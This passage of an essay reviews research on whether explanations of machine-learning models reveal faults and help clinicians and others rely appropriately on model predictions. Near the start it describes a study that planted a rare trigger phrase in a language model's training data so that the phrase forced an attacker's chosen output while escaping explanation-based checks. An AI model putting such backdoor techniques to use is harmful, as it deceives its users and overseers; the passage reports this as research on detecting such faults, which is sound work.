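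The tester would have to think of ticking the box, though. Someone who read all of model B's weights would see the 30 points without having suspected anything. Stress tests do not fully replace this advantage of readable models.

The same advantage is harder to get from an explanation of a neural network. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a language model to predict which messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages, as an attacker might. When enough training messages contained the phrase, adding it to a new message produced the attacker's chosen prediction at least 99 per cent of the time. Planting the phrase barely changed the results of their prediction-based check on messages without it. Their explanations of those messages did not reveal the fault either, because the phrase was not there to affect them.

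The explanations worked better for a simpler, linear model of the same task. A score for how much the explanations had changed rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger. But elsewhere the study sets the cut-off for an unacceptable change at 0.20, so even the most heavily corrupted model would have passed. The theorem is a good reason to look inside a model, but people who do may still find nothing wrong with a faulty one.

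### Shortcuts nobody suspected

The second step of the argument needs more than a list of relevant features. If a model relies on both the lungs and a letter in the corner of the image, a faithful explanation of its prediction for one X-ray may show only the lungs, perhaps because that X-ray has no letter. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to people who did not already suspect it. Adebayo had also led the study in which some saliency maps barely changed when a network's parameters were randomised.

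The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to judge the maturity of the bones. The other shortcuts were stripes and a blurred background. To check that a network had learned a shortcut, they added it to images the network had put in other categories. If this moved more than 85 per cent of them into the category linked to the shortcut, the researchers counted the network as relying on it. If it moved fewer than 10 per cent for every shortcut and category, they counted the network as normal.

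They tried three kinds of explanation:

- **Saliency maps**, made by four different methods.
- **Concept activation**, in which the user names a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how strongly the network's output depends on it.
- **Training-image ranking**, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the saliency maps usually marked it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, treating 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal, so the maps tended to mark the tag even when the network did not use it. The saliency maps and the concept method were both poor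 at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

A person who does not know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reliably reveal the shortcut in this situation, although their figures are less clear. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave different maps for networks that used the tag and networks that did not, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak. But a hospital usually has only one network and cannot compare it with a normal copy, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand gives little hint that the problem is a tag.

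The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
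|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept activations clearly rejected the model with the shortcut. Saliency maps and concept activations were still of some use without a warning, since they lowered the median for the faulty model by one point. But a median of 3 suggests only that people doubted the model, and a hospital needs someone to find the fault.

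In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity scores are very hard to interpret. In a simple artificial task, an ideal map scored 1.000 for revealing a known shortcut, and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. They replaced the scores with a program that predicts from an explanation alone whether the network behind it used a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, and tested the program on explanations from 60 networks it had not seen. On one set of simple pictures, where guessing would have been right half the time, the program was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with saliency maps and about 80 to 89 per cent with influential training images.

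Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about shortcuts that people cannot see. However, they trained their program on networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. A hospital that does not know which shortcut to look for cannot train such a program, so the result does not yet solve the hospital's problem.

Saliency maps helped DeGrave and colleagues find the letters on the Covid-19 X-rays. But those letters were easy to see, and the researchers had good reason to look for a fault because the detectors had already done badly on images from elsewhere. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) similarly thinks that saliency maps can be very useful for finding glaring shortcuts but give little understanding of a model as a whole. Each map covers one image and shows doctors where to look, but not what to look for there. If a map marks the left lung,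 the network may have responded to signs of disease or to how sharp the image is in that area.

Grote also points out that experts do not always know what is relevant. Many diseases have no known biological markers. If an explanation shows a model relying on something unfamiliar, doctors may be unable to tell whether the model has found a new sign of the disease or an accident of the data. Rejecting every unfamiliar feature would avoid some shortcuts, but it would also discard real discoveries.

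### When relevant features stop working

A model may still fail in use even if its explanation is complete and it uses nothing that an expert would object to. Any doctor would agree that heart rate is relevant to pneumonia, but in the pneumonia records 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital's monitors automatically recorded a normal rate of 72, the model would use a part of its curve where it had no training data. Aboutaleb and colleagues explain that beyond the range of the training data, the shape of a fitted model is arbitrary unless the modeller adds assumptions about how the relationship continues. The same applies to a gap this wide within the range.

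The records of blood urea, which can indicate kidney damage, had a similar problem. The model assigned a lower risk to patients whose urea nobody had measured, apparently because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. If a hospital started testing everyone, the model could no longer use a missing test as a sign of low risk, although urea would be as medically relevant as before. A careful reader of the curves could spot both problems, but someone who saw only a list of important features would probably accept "heart rate" and "urea" as reasonable.

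A model that relies on the right features can also fail because its inputs are poor. Grote cites a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. A network that responded only to retinal damage would probably have had the same trouble, because the damage would have been hard to see.

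Grote therefore says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. It isn't necessary because developers could train the model on larger and more varied data, or remove the misleading cues. He doubts that either approach is enough in medicine, where datasets are often small and there are too many possible cues to remove.

He still favours readable models, under certain conditions. His main example is a network for breast X-rays that compares a suspicious area with typical examples it has learned with the help of radiologists' outlines. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote notes that it is unclear how the network compares with an unconstrained one, or whether it helps doctors make fewer mistakes. If doctors had to choose, he would prefer a model that they understand and that works steadily in different hospitals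 to one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others. That preference is sensible, but a readable model does not necessarily work steadily, so someone still has to test it in different hospitals. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that once people have specified where and why they will use a model, evidence can sometimes settle the choice between accuracy and interpretability without any weighing of moral values.

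### From the model to the world

The third step assumes that if a model relies on relevant features, its predictions will remain good. The natural defence is that the model has picked up how the disease works, and the disease works in the same way everywhere. Oh and Jin's distinction between explaining a model and explaining the world counts against this defence. They describe a chain with two links:

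phenomenon ← model ← explanation

The explanation describes the model, and the model tracks the phenomenon. People check the first link by comparing the explanation with the model, and the second by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Neither check examines how the phenomenon works, so making either one stricter would not show this.

For example, suppose a model accurately predicts which hospital patients will fall, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies heavily on whether they take sleeping pills. Doctors agree that sleeping pills are relevant. The pills may make patients unsteady, or restless patients may be more likely both to ask for pills and to get out of bed and fall. The predictions and the explanation could be the same in both cases. If the hospital stops giving out sleeping pills, the model will predict fewer falls, which will be right only if the pills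 were causing them.

Oh and Jin concede that a model may not need to work the way the world does in order to predict it. If a model has predicted outcomes accurately across a population, people can be justified in believing its predictions for that population without knowing why it succeeds. Oh and Jin object when scientists use an explanation of a model to make claims about causes or mechanisms.

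This concession defends predictive models but not the four-step argument. If a hospital relies on the model's record with similar patients, the record supports the prediction and the explanation adds little. If it relies on the explanation because conditions have changed, it needs to know whether the relationship between pills and falls will still hold. That is a claim about patients, so it needs evidence about patients, such as a trial or well-established medical knowledge.

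Oh and Jin allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but they think a hypothesis deserves attention only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) had earlier argued, similarly, that approximate post hoc explanations can contribute to scientific understanding, provided that scientists acknowledge the approximation and rigorously test the resulting hypotheses. DeGrave and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they edited X-rays to check what their saliency maps had suggested.

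### Why a bad explanation usually counts for more

In the asthma case, the project decided against using an accurate network because of a single bad rule. A clean explanation, one in which experts find nothing wrong, is rarely as strong a reason to use a model. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that its detector relies on a shortcut. It uses an explanation method that gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of detectors without one. If the method catches 80 per cent of shortcuts, then out of 1,000 such detectors:

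- 300 have a shortcut, and the method catches 240 of them and misses 60;
- 700 have no shortcut, and the method gives a false alarm for 70 and a clean result for 630.

Among the 690 detectors with a clean result, 60 have a shortcut. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a shortcut from 0.3 to 60/690, or about 0.09, which is substantial evidence against one. But if the method catches only 20 per cent of shortcuts, it misses 240 of the 300. The probability after a clean result is then 240/870, or about 0.28, so the hospital learns almost nothing from it.

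| Shortcuts caught | Probability of a shortcut after a clean result | Probability of a shortcut after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Even an alarm from the weak method is informative. The method finds few shortcuts, but it seldom raises a false alarm, so an alarm is twice as likely when there is a shortcut as when there isn't.

Whether an alarm or a clean result is stronger evidence depends on the method's error rates. Let s be the share of shortcuts that the method catches and a the share of shortcut-free models that it wrongly flags. An alarm multiplies the odds of a shortcut by s/a, and a clean result divides them by (1 − a)/(1 − s). If the method is better than chance, an alarm is the stronger evidence when s is less than 1 − a. When a is 10 per cent, for example, the method must catch fewer than 90 per cent of shortcuts. If it caught 95 per cent,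 a clean result would be the stronger evidence and would reduce the probability of a shortcut from 0.3 to about 0.02.

In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, saliency maps also gave false alarms, often marking the tag when the network ignored it. If a method catches 80 per cent of shortcuts but gives an alarm for half of the networks without one, an alarm raises the probability of a shortcut only from 0.3 to about 0.41. A hospital should therefore confirm a suspicious map before rejecting the detector, for example by removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes.

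Whatever a method's error rates, one serious fault can make a model unfit for a use, but ruling out one fault does not rule out the others. Suppose the detector has a separate probability of 0.2 of failing because the hospital's equipment is different. Before anyone looks at an explanation, the probability that the detector has neither problem is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A clean result from the better method raises this to about 0.73. Even a perfect method for finding shortcuts could not raise it above 0.8, because it would give no information about the equipment.

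### When a clean explanation supports a model

An explanation that shows no fault in a model is good evidence when the method would probably have revealed any fault that existed. Hospitals can measure how likely this is by planting a fault. If staff worry that a model relies on tags on X-rays, they can add tags to some training images, train several networks, and count how often the explanation method reveals the tag to people who do not know about it. The result applies only to similar shortcuts, because a method that reliably finds tags may still miss a blurred background.

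People who use explanations to check a model also have to look at the right cases. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible shortcut to examine images that contain it, and to request the explanation for the category linked to the shortcut. For example, if the suspected shortcut is a tag on some X-rays, a normal-looking explanation map for an untagged X-ray is very little evidence about whether the model relies on tags.

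Doctors can check every weight or curve in a small readable model, so they are unlikely to miss a feature that the model uses directly. If they find no problems, that is much stronger evidence than finding none in a handful of saliency maps. They can still miss a harmless-looking feature that stands in for another one, and to catch it they need to know how the hospital recorded the data.

To support predictions in new conditions, the explanation must also be combined with evidence from outside the model. Suppose a model predicts how quickly a drug will leave a patient's body, and a faithful explanation shows that the prediction depends on kidney function roughly as physiologists would expect. They have independent evidence that the kidneys remove this drug, and no reason to think that kidneys work differently in another city. A hospital there then has some reason to expect good predictions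 before testing the model on its own patients, though it should still check that its laboratory measures kidney function in the same way.

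## Trust in practice: whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

After a hospital has spent months checking a model, a doctor may have only a minute to decide whether to accept its prediction about a patient. Designers often put an explanation beside the prediction, hoping it will help her accept the right predictions and notice the wrong ones. In most experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept predictions but not much better at choosing which to accept.

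### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, and trustworthiness is whatever makes that attitude deserved, such as accurate predictions for similar patients. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, use "trust calibration" to mean the balance between the two. A designer can upset this balance by raising trust without improving the model, and an explanation that merely looks right may have this effect.

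Reliance is what people do with a prediction, which can differ from how much they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that someone may have to rely on a system they do not trust, or may trust a system just because it agrees with them. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

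Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions about 100 patients and gets 70 right. These invented figures compare a doctor's decisions without an explanation, with one that only persuades her, and with one that helps her to spot errors:

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted (of 70) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 30) | All predictions accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 21 | 65 | 77 |
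| Persuasive | 63 | 9 | 84 | 72 |
| Helps to spot errors | 63 | 24 | 69 | 87 |

The persuasive explanation produces the most trust and the worst decisions. More generally, let p be the share of predictions that are correct, a the share of correct predictions the doctor accepts, and b the share of wrong ones she accepts. Her share of right decisions is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The persuasive explanation raises a by 10 percentage points, so she gains 0.7 × 10 = 7 right decisions. It also raises b by 40 points, so she loses 0.3 × 40 = 12. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the same explanation would improve her decisions, because she would gain 9 and lose 4. In that case, however, she would do better still by accepting every prediction.

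A doctor who accepts a correct prediction may have already reached the same conclusion herself. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore asked people to decide before and after seeing the prediction. Researchers can then count how often people who were initially wrong switched to a correct prediction, and how often people who were initially right rejected a wrong one.

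Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, a model predicts that both will repay, and only one does. Judged by outcomes, a banker who accepted both predictions relied on the model appropriately once and inappropriately once, even though the banker could not distinguish the applicants from their records. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when people follow the model in cases where it can be expected to outperform them, which is fairer to the banker. Counting outcomes still works for comparing explanations over many decisions, since bad luck should affect the users of each explanation about equally.

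### Experiments before 2025

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

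People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it would usually have improved their estimates. For a test apartment with three bathrooms and only one bedroom, the formula's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

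The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In a third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. People can therefore miss a readable model's error even when the formula contains a clue to it.

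Other studies had reported that people made better decisions with explanations, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone correctly classified 51 per cent of hotel reviews as genuine or fake, people with the model's help 75 per cent, and the model alone 87 per cent. Anything that made people accept more of the model's predictions would have improved the results, and using the model alone would have improved them further.

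Bansal and colleagues instead looked for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people and used models about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had a model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw highlighted words or a short written argument.

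On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer reached 88 per cent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. When the model was wrong about a beer review or logic question, explaining its answer made people less accurate. When it was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer made them more accurate, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes.

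Most participants in these experiments had no professional expertise in the task, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without a model, they were 73 per cent accurate. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when each prediction came with an image-based explanation. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

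The explanations might have reduced the harm by about 2 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations could have had a useful benefit, though even 7.2 points would not have offset the whole loss. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

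A study that uses only correct predictions cannot show whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but it included only cases in which the advice was right, so people who accepted all of the advice would have had a perfect score.

### Newer reviews and language models

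Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means differences in explainability account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust. This is evidence against the assumption that explaining a system will make people trust it much more. However, the analysis does not measure whether people trusted the right predictions, and two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires.

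Raees and Papangelis reviewed only experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and found mixed results. They report that explanations based on important features or similar examples had no effect. People did better when they had to think harder before accepting an answer, or were offered a second opinion.

The evidence from medical imaging is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, judged only eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, to have a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 per cent when they also had saliency maps, but the last increase was not significant. Another compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual explanations scored best for understanding,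 trust and satisfaction, none of which measures whether people made better decisions.

Language models have changed what counts as an explanation, because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Some answers came with supporting details, links to sources, or both. The table gives the percentage of answers that people accepted:

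| Shown with the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

When people saw only the answers, they accepted more wrong ones than correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations led people to accept more answers of both kinds, but the increase was larger for correct answers. Because half the answers were correct, this improved overall accuracy by about 3 points. Sources improved it by about 8 points, helping people both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones.

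Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that people would struggle to check. They gave high school graduates questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Again, the table gives the percentage of answers that people accepted:

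| Shown with the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not quite support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The group shown the full reasoning and the group shown arguments on both sides both judged 60.4 per cent of the answers correctly. Arguments on both sides might still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, because acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 points in that group.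 But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

People's opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They rated one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They rated the full reasoning helpful for this only 56.5 per cent of the time. They accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 36 per cent when they did not, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent).

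The most encouraging recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others received help from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

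Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but radiologists accepted about 30 per cent of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning and between 25 and 31 per cent of those that came without it. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, with 80 per cent of its diagnoses correct compared with 75 per cent otherwise. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but the advantage was not significant among the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning may therefore have helped mainly because the advice was better and radiologists were readier to follow it when it was right. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so this was not complementary performance either.

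The format with five diagnoses did worse, although it resembles how doctors normally work. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five can seem complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else.

The newer experiments do not overturn the older finding that explanations often make people accept wrong answers. But they suggest that the content of an explanation matters, since providing sources reduced over-reliance and providing an argument for the answer did not.

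### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system predicts that a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Someone who sees only the answer must trust it or solve the maze. If the system also highlights a path, they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

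A cited passage can work the same way. If a system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a reliable biography that confirms it, the reader can check the answer in seconds. Highlighted words in a film review are much less useful for judging whether the reviewer liked the film. A reviewer may praise the special effects at length and then call the film terrible, so a system can highlight real praise and still give the wrong answer.

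A prognosis is even harder to check. Suppose a model predicts a 30 per cent chance that a patient's cancer will return within ten years, and the explanation attributes most of the risk to the size of her tumour. The doctor can check the tumour's size, but not whether the cancer will return. Even after ten years, one patient's outcome could not show whether 30 per cent was the right figure. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which depends partly on events that nobody can know in advance.

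An explanation can help people check a prediction without being faithful to how the model made it. For example, if a system highlights a path through a maze and the path reaches the exit, the maze has a solution, even if the system arrived at its answer by some other method. A faithful explanation, meanwhile, may be too long to check. But an unfaithful explanation is useful only for checking single decisions. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will work in another hospital still needs an explanation that describes the model correctly.

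Fok and Weld support their proposal with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the system together outperformed either alone. The pair also outperformed either alone in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well when they saw only the system's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published. A tougher test would classify them before anyone knew whether they worked.

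They suggest some tests of this kind. Highlighting 90 per cent of a path should still help, because people have little left to check. If the question is which of three exits is closest, highlighting a path to one exit should not help, but highlighting the shortest paths to all three should. Checking can also work in only one direction, since a highlighted path that crosses a wall does not show that the maze has no solution.

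Kim and colleagues tested the proposal more recently by giving people sources, which let them check a factual answer. The sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, which supports the proposal. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. People were right 60 per cent of the time when they opened one and 49 per cent when they did not, although those who opened sources may also have been more careful in other ways. Some people said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. Most links in the experiment led to accurate information, but links to poor sources could make over-reliance worse if people don't open them.

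People can sometimes check whether an explanation contradicts itself. One wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so something else about those questions may have made people suspicious.

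### Explanations as material for critical engagement

Doctors may be able to use an explanation even when it cannot prove that a model's prediction is right. *Critical Engagement* describes a doctor who has decided on one treatment when a model recommends another. She learns that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and finds a genetic link between that ethnicity and a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. If she had found that the model was wrong to connect the two, she would have had a good reason to reject its advice.

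She would have reached the same decision by deferring to an opaque model that made the same recommendation, but she has also learned something she can use with her next patient. *Critical Engagement* also cites a model of cardiac arrest patients who were supported by a heart-lung machine. The model associated their outcomes with creatinine, a substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, and researchers developed a new score that included it.

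This modest argument gives hospitals a reason to prefer a transparent model, but they must weigh that reason against any loss of accuracy or efficiency. The argument applies only if people can read the model itself or an explanation that closely matches how it works. *Critical Engagement* accepts that neither may be possible for some of the best models.

Besides reading the explanation, the doctor in the example forms her own opinion first and then looks for independent evidence. Some experiments support forming an opinion first. In the apartment study, people who saw the formula corrected its errors better when they had already made their own estimates, and Raees and Papangelis report benefits from methods that make people think before accepting advice. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which doctors benefited more from suggestions that came before they had formed a hypothesis.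 Asking a doctor for an early opinion may protect her from bad suggestions but also make her slower to accept good ones.

Critical engagement is close to what Fok and Weld recommend when the explanation points to something a doctor can look up or examine. But if the explanation is only that a large tumour raises the risk, she probably knew that already. She may also accept reasons that match her expectations and explain away those that do not. Experiments that score each decision separately would miss much of the benefit described in *Critical Engagement*. Researchers would have to test doctors later, on new patients and without the model, to find out whether they had learned from the explanations.

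### Showing uncertainty or past results

A hospital could also show how likely a prediction is to be right without explaining how the model reached it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the model's answer and confidence did better on all three tasks than people working alone or the model alone. The researchers first had to correct the confidence scores for the reviews because the original scores did not match how often the model was right.

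A doctor can use a model's confidence to decide which predictions to check, but not to tell which of several equally confident predictions are wrong. If a model is 80 per cent confident in its prediction for each of 100 patients and is well calibrated, she should expect about 20 errors but won't know which predictions are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which, for this reason, confidence scores improved people's calibration of trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. Raees and Papangelis also list showing uncertainty among the methods that did not improve appropriate reliance.

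Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the model's confidence. When the model was confident, people saw only an explanation supporting its answer. When it was not, they also saw one supporting the next most likely answer. People agreed with the model less often when it was uncertain, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve; someone who doubts a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

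Past results can support a more specific policy for when to rely on a model. Fok and Weld describe a user who knows that a system rarely gives false positives, and so accepts its positive results and examines only the negative ones. A hospital could also tell doctors how often a model had been right about patients over 80, or about patients whose X-rays came from a portable machine. A prognosis model can have such a record even though nobody can verify its predictions when it makes them.

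People still need to know how to interpret a model's accuracy record. Newen and colleagues asked participants to compare two image classifiers. The first was 99 per cent accurate on one set of images and 80 per cent accurate on another, while the second scored 95 and 90 per cent. The researchers reasoned that people should trust the second more, because the first classifier's large gap suggested that it had memorised its data. A doctor who saw only the 99 per cent figure might choose the less trustworthy classifier.

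### What short experiments cannot show

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and tested people who would never use the model at work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI system. Participants may care less about a wrong answer than a doctor who could harm a patient. They also have fewer interruptions and no colleagues to consult.

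*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* describes a simulated intensive care unit where doctors examined a mannequin and read the patient's records. An experimenter playing a nurse then asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs for the next hour. This simulation is much closer to medical work than an online survey, but each doctor saw only six patients.

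Models in experiments also make far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Half the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, and participants may become suspicious after noticing a few mistakes. If a model is wrong about one patient in 100, a doctor who sees 20 patients has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no errors. After months of good predictions, she may stop reading the explanations.

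Researchers include so many errors to keep the number of decisions manageable. Suppose explanations reduce acceptance of wrong predictions from 50 to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect, a study needs nearly 400 wrong predictions in each group, even if every decision is independent. With one error per 100 predictions, that means nearly 40,000 decisions in each group.

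Explanations could also prove more useful over time than they appear in a short experiment. A radiologist who saw a model's explanations every day might learn that it does poorly on a certain kind of scan. She might learn this from its mistakes alone, but only if she found out about them. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they were right, whereas a doctor may wait years to learn whether a prognosis was correct, or never find out.

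Spitzer and colleagues call for field experiments and longer studies. A hospital that follows the FDA draft's advice to test people and models together could randomly assign some doctors to see explanations and others to see only predictions and past results. It could then compare their decisions and their patients' health over a year or more. It should also test both groups occasionally without the model, because doctors who rely on it every day may get worse at noticing its errors.
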